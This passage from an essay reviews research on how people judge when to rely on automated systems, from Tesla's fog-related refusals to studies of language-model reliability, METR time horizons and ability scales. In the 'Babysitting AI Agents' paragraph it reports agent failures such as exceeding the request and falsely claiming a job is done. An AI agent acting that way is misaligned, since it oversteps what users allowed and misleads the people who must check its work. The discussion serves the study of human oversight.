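of its refusals are unnecessary. Drivers may then look for ways around it, and the manufacturer has a reason to make it less sensitive. NHTSA's letter asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and needless braking linked to poor visibility, and whether those changes led the software to miss more real cases.

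A refusal during a journey also requires somebody to take over. If the system switches itself off as it enters a fog bank, it hands control to a driver who may be unprepared, just as driving becomes harder. It would do better to refuse before the journey or to slow down while it prompts someone to take over. The ISO standard on design domains requires a fallback manoeuvre for a similar reason, but partial automation normally relies on the driver as the fallback.

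The evidence favours having the car automatically refuse driver assistance in conditions it can detect without relying on the sensors those conditions impair. For other conditions, it favours responsibility training, with a short list of serious conditions that drivers can recognise themselves rather than a long list of limits. The evidence does not support leaving everything to the car, because drivers still have to notice fog that the software misses. This requires their attention, and manufacturers can loosen the rules on that too. Tesla's release notes for version 15 include less strict monitoring of drivers who choose the faster driving profiles, which give them less time to respond to a missed fog bank.

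## General-purpose AI models, where the conditions are kinds of task

With a general-purpose AI model, the conditions that matter most are the kind of task and how the user words it. A driver does one task in changing weather, but the user of such a model keeps changing the task. She may ask a language model, a program that takes and produces text, to check a contract and then add up her expenses. She may also give a longer job to an agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files by itself.

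ISO listed the conditions for roads in advance, but nobody can do the same for the tasks given to a general-purpose model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) points out that many uses, such as answering a firm's emails, have no benchmark, or standard set of test questions. Small differences between tasks can also affect whether a model succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after some swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Newer models are far more capable but still uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image.

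Success on one task is therefore weak evidence of success on another that looks similar. Suppose a user thinks a model gets either 95 or 40 per cent of any given kind of task right, and that both are equally likely. Her initial estimate of its chance of success on a task is 67.5 per cent. One correct answer should raise her estimate to 79 per cent for tasks of the same kind. But if a similar-looking task has only a 30 per cent chance of being the same kind for the model, and the model's reliability on one kind is unrelated to its reliability on another, her estimate for that task should rise only to 71 per cent.

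### Generalising from one answer

Vafa and colleagues start from the fact that people choose what to use a model for. If h(x | f) is the share of a person's use of model f that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, her success rate is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x).

A more capable model can have a lower success rate if its user gives it tasks it can't do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows that and uses it for nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees some correct answers, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and uses it equally for all three kinds of task. The first user's success rate is 100 per cent and the second's is 67 per cent.

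An online survey used questions from 79 benchmark tasks to study how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers trained software to pick pairs likely to prompt a revision, and collected 18,972 responses. According to the patterns this software learned, people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

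The researchers then tested how well such beliefs fit eight real models. With y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b as the person's belief that the answer will be correct, each case scores

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b).

The number α sets how much wrong answers count. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The team divided the total by the highest possible score, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows four of the models.

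| Model | Relies above 50% | Relies above 90% | Relies above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models and scored best at the 50 per cent threshold, but worst at the 99 per cent threshold. This is probably because its users have usually just seen a correct answer, which makes them more confident about the next question even when GPT-4 will get it wrong. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends mostly on this misplaced confidence. Judging by the scores, people would on average give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 per cent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 per cent.

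That difference is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and software's estimates of people's beliefs, so GPT-4's last place could be partly chance. The evidence is stronger that GPT-4 loses its clear lead when errors have serious consequences. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people's expectations may have changed since.

### Judging an answer after reading it

A user can also read an answer before deciding whether to rely on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which participants could not see.

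Their measure of resolution, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people's confidence in the models' answers scored 0.59 or 0.60. The models therefore produced usable information about their errors that did not reach the people reading their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People may overestimate the models less in ordinary use.

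In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and had better resolution. Their final answers were no more accurate, because few knew the subjects. When they overruled a model, they were right in 33 per cent of cases and the model in 39 per cent.

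### A model of uneven reliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out mathematically how much uneven reliability harms someone who can't see where it is high or low. His model has four main assumptions.

1. Tasks lie along a line, and the right answer changes along it like a random walk. Neighbouring tasks have similar answers, but even a short step can change the answer noticeably.
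2. The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points, on average λ of them per unit of length.
3. Between two known points, it fills in answers along a straight line.
4. The user knows how good the AI is on average but can't see the points.

For a task at distances a and b from the known points on either side, the expected squared error is

ab / (a + b).

Error is therefore largest in the middle of a long gap, and users' tasks fall in long gaps more often than the number of such gaps suggests. Gans compares this to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the gap around a task is, on average, twice as long as the average gap, and the average squared error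 is 1/(3λ).

Using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the squared error divided by q, and doing without it is worth 0. The number q is the error at which using the AI stops being worthwhile, so it is small when mistakes are costly. Someone who has to use the AI for everything or nothing should use it only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

Gans's main result is that a benchmark with one question from each gap would show only half the error that users experience, and would lead people to adopt the AI too early.

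Knowing the local error helps a user a great deal near this threshold. If q is 1/(3λ), a user without that knowledge gains nothing. By Gans's formulas, a user who could see the expected error on each task would use the AI for about 61 per cent of tasks and gain an average of 0.34 per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1. To gain as much by using an AI for every task, a user would need one with about 50 per cent more known points.

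Doubling the number of known points halves the average error, but the longest gaps stay just as long relative to the average. This may be why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise. But the model is purely theoretical, and the factor of two depends on how the benchmark samples tasks. As one correction, Gans recommends sampling tasks the way users encounter them, so that the benchmark measures the error users experience.

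### What a user can learn from experience

In Gans's account, a user learns where the AI is reliable by trying tasks, checking the results and assuming that similar tasks have similar reliability. The fastest learner he considers always tests the task she is least sure about. After t tests, the greatest uncertainty she can still have about any task is roughly proportional to

γ_t / t,

where γ_t is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole pattern of reliability. It grows faster when tasks differ in more ways that affect reliability. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, halving this limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and about 20 times as many if they differ in ten. Someone who always gives the AI the same kind of form to fill in can therefore learn its weaknesses much sooner than someone who asks it about anything.

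This result is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains, so it guarantees that a systematic tester will learn at least that fast. It doesn't rule out faster learning, although Gans calls it a speed limit on learning. Most users will learn more slowly because they won't deliberately test an AI on tasks where they expect it to fail.

A user who relies on the AI only where she believes it is safe gets no new evidence about the other tasks. If an update makes the AI reliable on some of them, she may never find out. Gans assumes that updates never make the AI worse at anything, but in the tests by Bansal and colleagues, ordinary retraining introduced new errors.

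To learn from experience, users must also notice failures, which is difficult when an agent works alone for a long time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures such as exceeding the request or falsely reporting that a job was done. The failures they rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than did users who had only imagined it. The study recorded opinions rather than counting missed failures, and it left out cases where an agent lacked the ability to do the task.

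### When a tool fails at easy tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people abandon a tool that fails at something simple. The study used 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw one, three or five errors. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for half of the groups and on the most complex for the other half.

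Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth. A participant who expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average earnings, would bid 45 cents after seeing the tool make one error, 35 after three and 25 after five.

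The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. More errors reduced use, but bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with 20 cents in this calculation. Participants may have had good reason to bid differently from the calculation, since their own instructions could be better or worse than those in the demonstration.

Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The result is consistent with a real effect of up to about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Participants did expect AI to be significantly less useful after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones.

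Average bids also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails, since bidding low for simple diagrams and high for complex ones could give the same average as bidding equally for both. Anthis and colleagues suggest that an unusual pattern of errors may not put people off if it is clear enough to learn. For example, people readily rely on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In this experiment, the pattern followed the complexity of the diagrams, which was easy to see, whereas people have no such visible difference to help them predict failures on two almost identical puzzles.

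### Success as a function of task length

Developers and testers could spare users some of this learning by publishing a performance function. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one with a single variable, the time a task takes a skilled person. It runs a model on many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls H the 50 per cent time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put H at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

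A model that fails half the time is of little use to someone who can't easily check its work, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose the 50 per cent horizon, H, is 300 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of that, or 60 minutes. The ratio is invented, but it determines the rest of the curve.

| Success rate the user needs | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 minutes |
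| 80% | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4 minutes |

An operator who gets 90 per cent of such tasks right herself should therefore hand over only those shorter than 23 minutes, if her errors and the model's do equal harm and the time she spends doesn't matter. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which is far below the 50 per cent horizons at the time.

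METR's tasks are now too short to measure the time horizons of the strongest models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least that long. Predictions based on length also ignore everything else that makes a task hard, so two one-hour tasks get the same prediction even if the model nearly always succeeds at one and nearly always fails at the other.

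### Scales of ability and demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 variables instead of one. Each is a scale for something a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding what other people believe. Each scale has a written guide that describes its levels, from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. A language model used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings.

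The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Together, these abilities form a profile that people can compare with a task's demands. For example, a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

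Some scales measure features that make a task harder without requiring more skill, such as volume. A model has more chances to make a mistake on a list of ten simple sums than on a single sum.

To make more precise predictions, the team trained a separate program for each model to estimate the model's chance of success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives the programs' AUC and calibration error, averaged over the models with more weight on the accurate ones.

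| What was new in the test | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly predicted equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over between tasks, which is what users most need when they may give a model any kind of task. Predictions were still less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason step by step before answering. The tests covered models up to OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since overtaken, and few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the best models tested.

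Neither METR's curve nor these results measure whether people choose tasks better when they have the information. To use a time horizon, a user has to estimate how long the task would take a skilled person, which is hard in an unfamiliar field. To use an ability profile, she would have to rate the task on 18 scales, which she would probably need software to do. The software could then display a chance of success for each request, which would make the profile another competence report. A trial could give one group of users the horizon, another the profile and a third only an average score, then test how well each group predicts the model's success on new tasks.
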